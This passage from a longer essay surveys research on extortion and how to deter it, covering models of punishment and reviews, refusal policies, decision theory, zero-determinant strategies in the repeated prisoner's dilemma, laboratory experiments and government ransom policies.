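An inspector could change this. Suppose he looks at the garden after Grace has paid, and later gardeners ignore a complaint unless the inspector finds that the gardener who made it did his job. The chance of that finding rises steadily from zero if the gardener does no work to certainty if he does $200 worth. Suppose also that a complaint that later gardeners heed costs Grace $100.

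A gardener who does *e* dollars' worth of work now has an expected leverage of *e*/2 dollars. After subtracting the cost of his work, he keeps *e*/2 − *e*²/400, which is highest when *e* is 100. He therefore does $100 worth of work, which costs him $25, and demands $50. Grace pays because refusing would give her a 50% chance of losing $100. She gains $50 a month, half what she gained when nobody made threats.

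Grace has to let the gardener make a $25 profit to get him to work. More work would require a higher profit, and to get the full $200 worth, she would have to pay $200 and gain nothing.

The inspector can also make mistakes. If he found in favour of one in five gardeners who had done nothing, an idle gardener could extort money again. Grace could then gain at most about $28 a month, while a gardener's profit would rise to about $33, so gardeners would prefer the lenient inspector. Barron and Guo note that this preference matters when agents influence the investigation, as when a union decides how to look into its members' grievances. Grace has a reason to cheat too, and could trample the flower beds before the inspector arrived.

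Checking whether Grace paid usually doesn't help. A $99 payment on her bank statement could have been for gardening or for silence, and the lack of a payment could mean that she cheated an honest gardener or refused an idle one. Barron and Guo show that such checks can get gardeners to do some work only if the chance of detecting a payment rises with its size in an unusual way that leaves Grace exactly indifferent between two payments. Even then, later gardeners would sometimes have to punish her when she had done nothing wrong.

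### Relationships that last

Grace can also resist extortion if she and each gardener have a reason to stay on good terms. Suppose the gardeners live nearby, and getting on well afterwards is worth $27 to Grace and $27 to the gardener. They get on well only if both make the effort. Suppose a complaint also costs Grace $27.

If a gardener did the work and Grace refuses to pay him, she loses $54, half from his complaint and half from the end of their friendship. If he did no work but demands payment anyway, they fall out only if she pays. Refusing costs her $27 through his complaint, but paying would cost her the friendship, also worth $27, on top of the payment itself, so he can't extort anything. He also has to pay her $27 to make amends.

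Working therefore raises a gardener's pay by $54 and saves him another $27, so he is willing to do work that costs him up to $81, which gives Grace $180 worth of gardening. If getting on well were worth only $3 to each of them, she would get $60 worth. In Barron and Guo's model, the cost of the agent's work is at most three times what each side gains from a good relationship. Harsher complaints would not help, because they would raise what idle and hard-working gardeners can demand by the same amount.

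Barron and Guo use the General Motors car plant in Fremont, California, as an example of the danger of weak relationships. Workers there could file grievances against managers. Barron and Guo say that workers threatened to do so to get away with absenteeism and taking drugs during working hours, and that the resulting low productivity led to the plant's closure. They also blame formal incentives that rewarded everyone for keeping the production line running, which gave managers and workers little reason to cooperate on quality.

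Their source is an episode of the radio programme *This American Life*, and the story is disputed. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* calls most of the programme's account of the plant a myth. More than 700 grievances were outstanding when General Motors closed the plant in 1982, but a workforce with bad managers might file as many as one that was misusing the grievance procedure. The number of grievances can't show which it was, much as Grace's bank statement can't show whether she was cheating her gardeners.

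### When only some people extort

Barron and Guo don't expect everyone who can punish to misuse that power. In another version of their model, agents have to give something up to make their threats believable, and only some find it worthwhile.

In the simplest case, one gardener in five extorts whenever he can and the others never do. If a complaint costs Grace $100, she pays every gardener $100. The honest ones each do $200 worth of work and the extortionist does none, so she gains $60 a month on average. If a complaint costs her only $64, she pays each gardener $64, the honest ones each do $160 worth of work, and her average gain rises slightly, to $64. If half the gardeners were extortionists, Grace would do best when a complaint cost her $25.

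A few extortionists can therefore harm everyone. They take Grace's money and also make it sensible to weaken the punishment, so the honest gardeners work less and earn less. Barron and Guo add that harsh punishments are likely to attract extortionists, especially where people can easily join under several names.

### Reviews on Airbnb and eBay

Online marketplaces rely heavily on this kind of punishment because most buyers and sellers meet only once. Barron and Guo's main example is Airbnb, where hosts and guests review each other and a guest with bad reviews may have trouble renting again. In 2019 the journalist Allie Conti uncovered a network of hosts who moved guests to different accommodation at the last minute. The guests were entitled to ask for refunds, but the hosts discouraged this by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained.

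In April 2026, two cousins pleaded guilty to federal crimes connected with a scheme of this kind. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Cousins Plead Guilty to Federal Crimes*, they listed the same properties several times, rented to the highest bidder and invented plumbing problems to get rid of everyone else. They posted bogus negative reviews of guests who criticized them. They also used fake host names, which let them continue after one platform banned them. *Calabasas Man Gets Prison for Online Rental Scam* (2026) reports that one cousin was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and fined $15,000. He had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and his cousin to obstruction of justice, so neither conviction was for extortion.

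Barron and Guo recommend that Airbnb investigate hosts as well as guests, and that a host's bad review count more heavily against the guest when the investigation suggests the host kept his side of the bargain.

eBay had a similar problem in its early days, when buyers and sellers could both leave negative ratings. A buyer who complained about a seller could expect a complaint in return. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, quote a 2008 announcement in which eBay said that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers. Earlier research had found that buyers tended to leave negative ratings just before the deadline, apparently because sellers were then less likely to retaliate. Players in the laboratory had likewise punished more at their last opportunity.

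In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein and colleagues could measure the effect because buyers had been able to give anonymous star ratings for the previous year, which sellers could not retaliate against. Sellers had averaged about 4.71 stars out of five, and the change raised this by about 0.06. That small increase was nearly a third of the standard deviation between sellers, whose scores were tightly bunched. Sellers with below-average scores improved by 0.09.

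Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left eBay, so they concluded that the remaining sellers had started treating buyers better. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing business, and the rest to better behaviour. Part of the disagreement may arise because the exit rate doesn't capture sellers who lost most of their customers but stayed on eBay. Both studies found that buyers got better service once sellers could no longer retaliate, which makes eBay a useful check on the laboratory experiments with counter-punishment.

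eBay's solution left buyers with a threat that sellers could not answer. A buyer who can leave a bad review can demand a refund he doesn't deserve, and the online marketplace Etsy has a policy against this. Barron and Guo note that such policies have limited reach, because people can make the threat outside the platform's own messaging system. Anonymous ratings might help here too. If a seller can't tell who left which rating, she can't check whether a buyer she paid off has kept his promise.

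Firms can also use reports to protect themselves. The American bank Wells Fargo was accused of punishing employees who spoke up about fraud. It allegedly made false reports of unethical behaviour about them to FINRA, a body that oversees brokers. FINRA shared this information with prospective employers.

### Paying people to punish

The gardeners, hosts and sellers profited by threatening to punish someone. Punishers can also profit from the punishment itself, for example if a city pays police officers a bonus for every ticket they write. The cost of punishing extortionists discourages people from doing it, so a bonus looks like an easy solution.

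Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this with online participants in the United States. In their first experiment, 950 people each received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or give half to a stranger. Some knew that a third person could then take $5 or $10 from them, whether or not they had shared. Some also knew that this punisher would receive a bonus for doing so, but not how large it would be.

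About 58% shared without a punisher, 59% with an unpaid punisher, and 49% with a paid one. Whether the punisher could take $5 or $10 made no detectable difference.

The second experiment had 668 participants and lasted 12 rounds. Punishers received five cents each time they punished someone, and that was enough to change their behaviour:

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished people who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
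| Punished people who shared | 8% | 23% |

Paid punishers hurt far more innocent people, but the financial cost of sharing does not explain why people shared less when punishers were paid. At these rates, and with $10 at stake, someone facing an unpaid punisher could expect to end up with $14.90 by keeping the money and $9.20 by sharing it, so sharing cost $5.70. With a paid punisher, the figures were $12.80 and $7.70, so sharing cost only $5.10. People also shared less from the first round, before they had seen how paid punishers behaved.

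Alam and Rai think that paying people to punish makes their motives unclear. Someone who gives up money to punish selfishness shows that he disapproves of it. If he is paid to punish, he may only want the money, so the person he punishes can't tell whether sharing would have protected her or whether anyone expects her to share.

In a third experiment, with 994 people, the computer always took $10 from those who kept everything and never punished those who shared. Participants ended each round with $10 either way, so sharing cost them nothing. They shared more as the rounds went on, but those who thought the punisher was paid still shared less, even after eight rounds. This gap disappeared in a fourth experiment, where the rules openly prevented punishers from taking money from anyone who had shared.

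The rule removed the danger of undeserved punishment and also told people what the punishment was for, and either could explain that fourth result. Alam and Rai say further research needs to separate the two. They found the same basic effect in a game where people contributed to a common pool, but the evidence still comes from small games among strangers.

People seem not to expect any of this. Alam and Rai let 399 participants who stood to receive the shared money choose a kind of punisher, and told them to earn as much as they could. A paid punisher was the most popular choice, at 42.5%, and most who chose one preferred the harsher kind. That choice earned them $4.73 on average, compared with $5.84 for having no punisher. A community might therefore vote for bounties on extortionists and keep them even if they made things worse.

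These experiments don't involve extortion, because nobody could pay the punisher not to punish. An extortionist is paid when he doesn't punish, so he would rather threaten many people than punish many. The people he threatens would probably doubt his motives even more, though Alam and Rai did not test this.

### Accusing someone of extortion

A norm against extortion is especially easy to misuse because the offence may consist only of words spoken in private. Alice's neighbours could deter her from demanding $1,000 from Bob by making her lose more than that as soon as she threatened him, but they usually have only his word that she did. If they always believe him, he can demand money from Alice in exchange for not accusing her, even if she has threatened nobody, and the larger the sanction, the more he can demand.

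Suppose the neighbours believe a true accusation with probability *p* and a false one with probability *f*, and the sanction costs Alice *S* dollars. If she leaves Bob alone, he can still extort up to *f* × *S* from her with a false accusation. If she extorts $1,000 from him, she should expect to lose *p* × *S*. The sanction therefore deters her only if

(*p* − *f*) × *S* > $1,000.

If the neighbours believe 80% of true accusations and 20% of false ones, the sanction must exceed about $1,667 to deter Alice, and a false accuser can then demand up to about $333. If they believe 60% of true accusations and 40% of false ones, the sanction must exceed $5,000, and a false accuser can demand $2,000, which is more than Alice was going to ask for. If they can't tell true accusations from false ones at all, no sanction deters her, because behaving well doesn't make her any less likely to be punished.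 This is the same problem Grace had, with Bob's accusation in place of the gardener's complaint.

The neighbours therefore need to investigate before they punish anybody. A record of Alice's threat would help, as would a message in which Bob offered to keep quiet for money. Proof that one paid the other would help much less. If Bob paid Alice, he may have been buying something from her. If Alice paid Bob, she may have been compensating him for a threat she really made, or paying him not to accuse her falsely.

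Gossip is a poor substitute for an investigation. It resolved disagreements about reputations in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, but the simulated people reported their opinions honestly. People who can profit from a bad report have a reason to lie, and gossip would spread false reports as efficiently as true ones.

The neighbours could also punish false accusers. That would discourage Bob from inventing threats, but it might also discourage him from reporting real ones that he can't prove. It would also let Alice extort Bob by demanding money in return for not calling him a liar. Barron and Guo leave open how people can cooperate when both sides can extort each other.

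Compensation is difficult for a similar reason. If Bob has paid Alice $1,000, it seems fair for the neighbours to take it back from her and return it to him. But if they do this whenever they believe him, he can gain up to $1,000 from a false accusation even if Alice refuses to buy his silence, and the neighbours may start to doubt his motives when he is telling the truth. Returning the money only when he can prove that he paid it and that she threatened him would remove most of the temptation to lie, but leave many real victims with nothing.

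## Refusing to pay instead of retaliating

The neighbours have to work out whom to believe before they can punish an extortionist, but Bob can refuse to pay without having to persuade them. If Alice knows that he never pays, she has little reason to threaten him, because the threat can't earn her $1,000. A counterthreat instead raises what she could lose by threatening him.

Refusing also seems to avoid the moral problem with retaliation. Bob isn't threatening to hurt Alice, so he wouldn't violate even a norm against every kind of threat. A reputation for refusing to pay doesn't help him take anyone else's money, and nobody could mistake it for preparation to attack. If the policy fails, Alice's button does its damage, but Bob doesn't add to it by pressing his own.

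### Why extortionists might leave a refuser alone

The argument for refusing has three premises:

1. Alice can predict whether Bob will pay.
2. She makes the threat only if he is likely enough to pay, which for a demand of $1,000 means a chance above one in three.
3. Bob will refuse even if he believes that she will carry out the threat.

If all three are true, Alice never makes the threat and Bob keeps his $10,000.

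Refusing to pay can be the better policy even if her predictions are imperfect. Suppose she threatens only the people she expects to pay, and always presses the button when one of them refuses. If she is right 95% of the time, someone who always pays loses $950 on average, because she threatens him 95% of the time. Someone who never pays loses $500 on average, because she threatens him by mistake 5% of the time and destroys $10,000. Refusing is better if she is right more than ten times in eleven, so Bob wants her to be able to predict accurately whether he will pay.

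The second premise fails if Alice would enjoy pressing the button, or if she wants to frighten nineteen other people into paying. Refusing to pay doesn't discourage such an extortionist, though a counterthreat might.

The third premise is the most demanding for Bob. Once Alice has committed herself, he can keep $9,000 by paying or lose everything by refusing. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives a practical reason to refuse anyway, which is that paying encourages other people to extort you. If paying Alice led to nine more demands of the same size, paying all ten would cost Bob as much as refusing her. By contrast, a reputation for making trades is useful because it attracts more people who want to trade.

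A target can also deliberately make giving in worse for herself. Baumann mentions someone who announces publicly that she will never pay, so that she would lose her credibility if she did. Bob could sign a contract like Alice's and forfeit money if he pays. Refusing is gentler than retaliating, but Bob will find it much harder to stick to, because his forfeit would have to be above $9,000, which is all he would have left after paying. A commitment to press his own button would need a forfeit of just over $1,000, and Alice's forfeit only had to be above $500.

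### When Alice commits first

Alice may bind herself before Bob does. She can also commit herself to ignoring refusal policies, by threatening everyone and striking anyone who doesn't pay, whatever their reputation. Each of them can either respond to the other's plan or fix a plan regardless:

| | Alice checks whether Bob pays before threatening him | Alice threatens everyone and strikes anyone who refuses |
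|---|---|---|
| Bob checks whether Alice will strike before deciding | Unclear | Bob pays |
| Bob never pays | Alice makes no threat | Alice destroys Bob's money |

Alice and Bob would each like to be the one whose plan is fixed. The better refusal policies work against extortionists who take them into account, the more reason Alice has to ignore Bob's. Bob has the same reason to refuse even extortionists who ignore his policy. This is another game of chicken, and if neither gives way, they end up with the worst outcome.

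Better prediction doesn't determine whether the extortionist or the target wins. Baumann imagines two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse to pay, and the extortionist might foresee this and give up. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the extortionist verifiably commits to her threat, and that the target foresees this and pays.

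If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may even have the advantage. Baumann gives the example of an advanced AI system that can predict people perfectly while they can't predict it. A person could commit to refusing and know that the system would notice. The system couldn't influence the person by making a commitment of its own, because the person couldn't tell its commitments from its bluffs.

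Something else has to break the tie between Alice's commitment and Bob's. Bob would be in a stronger position if many possible targets agreed to refuse together. Alice benefits because her commitment is so much easier to make than his. The argument for refusing is sound for a target who made his policy known before any extortionist committed herself, but it helps him much less if he first considers the question when the threat arrives.

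### Correlated choices

How an agent should respond at that point depends partly on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A causal decision theorist judges an act only by its effects. Baumann notes that such an agent in Alice's position might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, so people could ignore her threats. In Bob's position, she would pay whenever the threat was credible enough.

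Other decision theories also consider how one agent's decision is linked to another's. If Alice's decision to threaten Bob depended on a prediction of what he would do, his refusing makes it more likely that she never threatened him. But she may already have threatened him by the time he uses this argument, and refusing won't change that. An updateless agent would refuse anyway, because that policy looked best before the threat arrived. Baumann suggests that such an agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. However, an updateless extortionist could equally decide to carry out every threat, and Baumann regards it as an open question how commitments work between such agents.

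Baumann also uses linked decisions to argue against extorting people. If Alice thinks that other people reason much as she does, her decision to extort Bob is evidence that somebody else will decide to extort her. When one threat in ten fails, an extortionist gains $850 on average and the target loses $1,900. Alice would do better to leave Bob alone if her decision to extort him raised the chance of someone extorting her by more than about 45 percentage points.

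A causal decision theorist would reject this argument, because Alice's choice does not affect what the others do. Someone who accepts it might still stop caring once she was sure nobody could threaten her, unless she was updateless. The argument protects Bob only from extortionists who reason this way and believe their choices are strongly correlated with other people's, and most extortionists have probably never considered it.

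### Paying some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the dangers of AI, has proposed a policy between always paying and never paying. He explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one child proposes how to divide twelve sweets and neither child gets any unless the second accepts.

Suppose the fair split of 12 sweets is 6:6 and the first child proposes to keep seven. The second should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The first can then expect slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, which is worse than proposing the fair split. If the first child proposes to keep eight, the second should accept with a probability somewhat further below 6/8, so that the first expects even less from a greedier proposal. With this rule, the second child gets almost 4.3 sweets on average from a 7:5 proposal, rather than the nothing they would get by rejecting every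 unfair split.

The rule also allows for honest disagreement about what is fair. Two children with slightly different ideas of fairness will still agree on a split most of the time. When one rejects a split, the other knows it isn't a punishment.

Bob can treat the default as the fair split. If he pays with a probability below 1/3, Alice can't profit from demanding $1,000. At 30%, for example, she expects to gain $300 from payments and lose $350 from pressing the button. The highest safe probability is the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand, so it falls as the demand rises:

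| Alice demands | Bob pays with a probability just below | His average loss if she strikes after every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 83% | $1,750 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $4,000 | 11% | $9,333 |

If Alice has bound herself and makes the $1,000 threat anyway, this policy costs Bob $6,000 more on average than paying, but $3,000 less than always refusing. As with a complete refusal, he hopes that she will see his policy in advance and never make the threat. The policy is most useful against small demands, where a complete refusal would put $10,000 at risk to save $100.

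This policy has weaknesses that complete refusal doesn't. Bob has to know what pressing the button would cost Alice, and she has an incentive to exaggerate. If she convinces him that it would cost her $2,000, he will pay almost two-thirds of the time, and she will gain nearly $500 on average. If he has no idea what it would cost her, he should go back to never paying.

Bob also has to refuse every time when the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, as with Grace's gardeners and their false complaints, because any chance of payment would make the threat profitable. He has to accept the result of the draw, too. If he rolls a die to decide and the result means losing $10,000, he will be strongly tempted to roll again.

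### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

People who deal with each other repeatedly can extort without making explicit demands. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These four payoffs are usually labeled *R*, *P*, *T* and *S*, in that order. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

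In 2012 the scientists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered what they called zero-determinant strategies for the repeated game. A player who uses one can fix a straight-line relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. The extortionate ones enforce

*s*X − *P* = *χ*(*s*Y − *P*),

where *s*X is the extortionist's average payoff, *s*Y is the target's, and *χ* is a number above 1 called the extortion factor. If *χ* is 3, for example, the extortionist's surplus over the payoff from mutual defection is three times the target's.

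She only has to remember the last round. She starts with 1 if she cooperated in that round and 0 if she didn't. Then she takes her own surplus from the round, subtracts three times the target's surplus, divides the result by 13, and adds it to her starting number. This gives the probability that she cooperates next:

| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus three times his | Chance that she cooperates next |
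|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 9/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 7/13 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a simple proof that her average surplus must be three times his. Each figure in the fourth column, divided by 13, is a change in her probability of cooperating. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes average out to zero, and therefore so do the figures in the column.

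If the target always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. She gets about 3.73 points a round and he gets about 1.91, which is the most he can get because he can only increase his own surplus by increasing hers three times as much. He can't escape by remembering more than the last round, either. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits the mathematician Ethan Akin with proving that strategies like hers can still control payoffs against players with longer memories.

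Whether this is extortion depends on what the two players would otherwise do. If they would both defect, the target gains 0.91 points a round, and the extortionist is only bargaining hard. If they would both cooperate, the target loses 1.09. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) compares the situation to a repeated ultimatum game, in which the target can accept an unfair split or sacrifice his own payoff to prevent it. If the target always defects, he gives up 0.91 points a round and the extortionist loses 2.73.

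With these payoffs, he can't push her average below 1. Her surplus and his always have the same sign, so he would have to average less than 1 too, which is impossible because they get at least 2 points between them in every round. He could do it only if *T* + *S* were less than 2*P*, meaning that the pair does worse when just one player cooperates than when neither does.

Roemheld gives an example where *R* is 10, *S* is 0, *T* is 11 and *P* is 9. If the target of an extortionist with a factor of 10 chooses his moves by tossing a coin, he gets about 8.75 points a round and the extortionist gets 6.46. If he always cooperated, he would get about 9.11 and she would get 10.09. Tossing a coin therefore lowers his score by 0.36 points and hers by 3.63. This is closer to retaliation than to refusal, because it leaves her with less than the 9 points she would get if they both defected.

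### Targets who don't adapt

Press and Dyson's extortionist sticks to her strategy while the target learns to cooperate. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse these roles and look for "unbending" strategies, which a target can stick to while the extortionist learns. Against an unbending target, she earns less the more unfairly she plays, so her best response is to split the payoffs equally.

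One such strategy is a generous counterpart of extortion. Its user accepts a larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. If he accepts twice the extortionist's loss, the average payoffs are as follows:

| Extortion factor | Target always cooperates: extortionist / target | Target is unbending: extortionist / target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 / 2.25 | 2.33 / 1.67 |
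| 3 | 3.73 / 1.91 | 2.20 / 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 / 1.31 | 2.05 / 1.11 |

An extortionist who wants to maximise her payoff will raise her factor against a target who gives in and lower it to 1 against one who is unbending. But if she never adapts, the unbending target earns less. At a factor of 3, he gets 1.40 points a round, while the target who gives in gets 1.91. Bob's refusal policy has the same problem, since it works only if Alice responds to it.

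Another unbending strategy came from a computer search for strategies that do well in the repeated game. A player using it always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never cooperates after exploiting a cooperating partner, and cooperates about half the time after being exploited. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) tested it in a spatially structured population. The share of players using it stayed almost constant as the extortionists raised their extortion factor, and its presence made cooperation more resilient. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) reports that an unbending player can restrain a much broader family of strategies than the extortionate ones.

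Chen and Fu also let the two players adapt at different speeds. Players who stayed unbending to some degree could enforce fairness even when they learned quickly. This is more encouraging for targets than the simple race to commit, because it suggests a refusal policy doesn't have to be completely rigid.

### Why extortion doesn't last in large populations

When extortion succeeds, it spreads, so extortionists start to meet one another and hold each other to a surplus of zero. In simulations, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortionists could break up a population of defectors, which then let more cooperative strategies take over. Extortionists did well in very small populations, where beating the other player matters more than earning a lot. With the payoffs used in the simulations, natural selection no longer favoured extortion in populations of more than about ten.

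The most successful strategy in larger populations was "win-stay, lose-shift", where a player repeats her last move if it went well and changes it if it went badly. Chen and Fu show that this strategy even beats extortionists in direct competition when *T* + *S* is less than 2*P*.

Extortion can last if extortionists and their targets belong to separate populations, because extortionists then never play against each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Neither could extort the other when they evolved at a similar pace, but when the microbes adapted faster, the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting quickly helped the microbes at first but made them easier to exploit in the long run. Landlords and tenants, or gangs and shopkeepers, may be more like these separate populations than like a single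 large one.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak 2026) studied much larger populations but did not single out extortion. With 1,000 players and random changes of strategy in 1% of updates, the population reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. With 100 players and rarer changes, it often stayed at low payoffs. There can be no extortion in a population at the maximum, since an extortionist with a factor of 3 and her fully cooperative target get 5.64 points between them when they could get 6.

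Nowak also found that cooperation usually ended because players who returned like for like gradually became too lenient. In large populations, a variety of strategies slowed this down. Refusal policies might erode similarly if extortion became so rare that nobody had to practise refusing.

### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 people each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person. Half faced an extortionate program, and half faced a generous one, which never earned more than its partner on average. Against either program, participants would have earned the most by always cooperating.

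Participants cooperated in 67.7% of rounds against the generous programs but only 34.2% against the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs, about 19 to 21 cents a round compared with about 24.

Refusing to cooperate punished the extortionate programs but also cost the participants money. A participant who cooperated 10% less often with the more extortionate program reduced its earnings by 2.9 cents a round and his own by 1.1 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the participants who faced an extortionate program didn't cooperate at all.

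Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, got the opposite result with 64 participants. Their game was much longer, at 500 rounds, and they told every participant that the partner was a computer.

| | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average score | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Participant's average score | 1.70 | 2.75 |
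| How often participants cooperated | 68% | 65% |

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), an expanded version with 256 participants, tested the two changes separately. Extortion did better only when participants both played 500 rounds and knew that they faced a computer. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the extortionate and generous programs did equally well. When they didn't know, the generous program did better, even over 500 rounds. In the last 60 rounds of the 500-round game, against participants who knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points per round, more than it could have got from mutual cooperation.

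Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness when dealing with a machine, and that they need time to learn how it behaves. Another explanation is that refusing might teach a person to behave better but can't change a program. Participants who knew they faced a computer were dealing with a perfectly committed extortionist, so they were in the same position as Bob after Alice has signed her contract. Many of them eventually paid, which was the best choice for them.

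People extort less reliably than programs do. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortionists resisted their partners' attempts to discipline them, but extortion was profitable only when they could earn a bonus for being competitive. Refusing to pay is a weak defence if the extortionist can find a more obliging partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power turned to extortion. They earned 27.1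 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for the powerful players who didn't, while the extortionists' partners earned only 16.1 cents.

### What targets expect of each other

A refusal policy is easier to keep if other people keep it too. In Andrighetto and Grieco's experiment, where one player could demand a share of what two others had earned, targets paid about twice as large a share of the demand after learning that the other target had paid at least 30%. The researchers attribute this to conformity. In the groups with this information, they detected no effect of punishment on how much targets paid.

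The shares paid by the two targets in a group quickly became more similar. In the first round, they differed by 42 percentage points on average. Once the targets could see each other's choices, the gap fell to about eight points, and it widened again only in the last round.

Telling people how others behaved didn't reduce extortion overall. With or without this information, targets paid about 33% of what extortionists demanded. Some groups settled on paying more and others on paying less, so the information can support a norm of paying as easily as a norm of refusing. Only 45 people took part in the version with this information, so a small change in the average would have been easy to miss.

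Andrighetto and Grieco also found some support for the practical argument against paying. Extortionists tended to demand more from targets who had paid more in the previous round.

### Ransoms

The best-known refusal policies are those of governments that won't pay terrorists for hostages. In Baumann's example, terrorists capture an American journalist and threaten to kill her unless the US government pays $1 million. Paying would make the terrorists more powerful, damage the country's standing and encourage other groups to demand ransoms. Baumann therefore thinks refusing may be better even for a government that values a citizen's life at much more than $1 million.

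Paying some of the time would help little here, because terrorists seem to lose so little by killing a hostage. If the loss were equivalent to $10,000, the government could pay at most about one ransom in a hundred without making kidnapping profitable. Also, the hostage suffers if the government's policy fails, whereas Bob at least risks his own money.

All the major Western powers signed a commitment through the G8, a group of large economies, not to pay such ransoms. According to Baumann, only the United States and Britain kept to it, while the others went on paying for their citizens. He suggests the others may have cared less about their international prestige. A government that pays also gets its citizen back, while the extra kidnappings it encourages may target other countries' citizens. Each government therefore has a reason to sign the commitment and then break it.

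A fair test of whether refusing to pay protects a country's citizens would compare how often terrorists kidnap citizens of countries that pay and of countries that don't. It would have to account for where those citizens travel, whether the terrorists know who pays, and whether the kidnappers want publicity, which they can get even if a country refuses to pay. The broken commitment doesn't show whether refusing protects citizens, and neither would a count of ransoms, because nobody can count the kidnappings that a successful policy prevents.

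Governments could strengthen a commitment like this by penalizing anyone who breaks it, including families and companies that pay privately. But "pay the kidnappers and we will fine you" is also a threat, and it is aimed at people who are already victims of extortion. Although Bob can refuse to pay without threatening anybody, a community that wants everyone to refuse may still have to decide which threats its norm allows.
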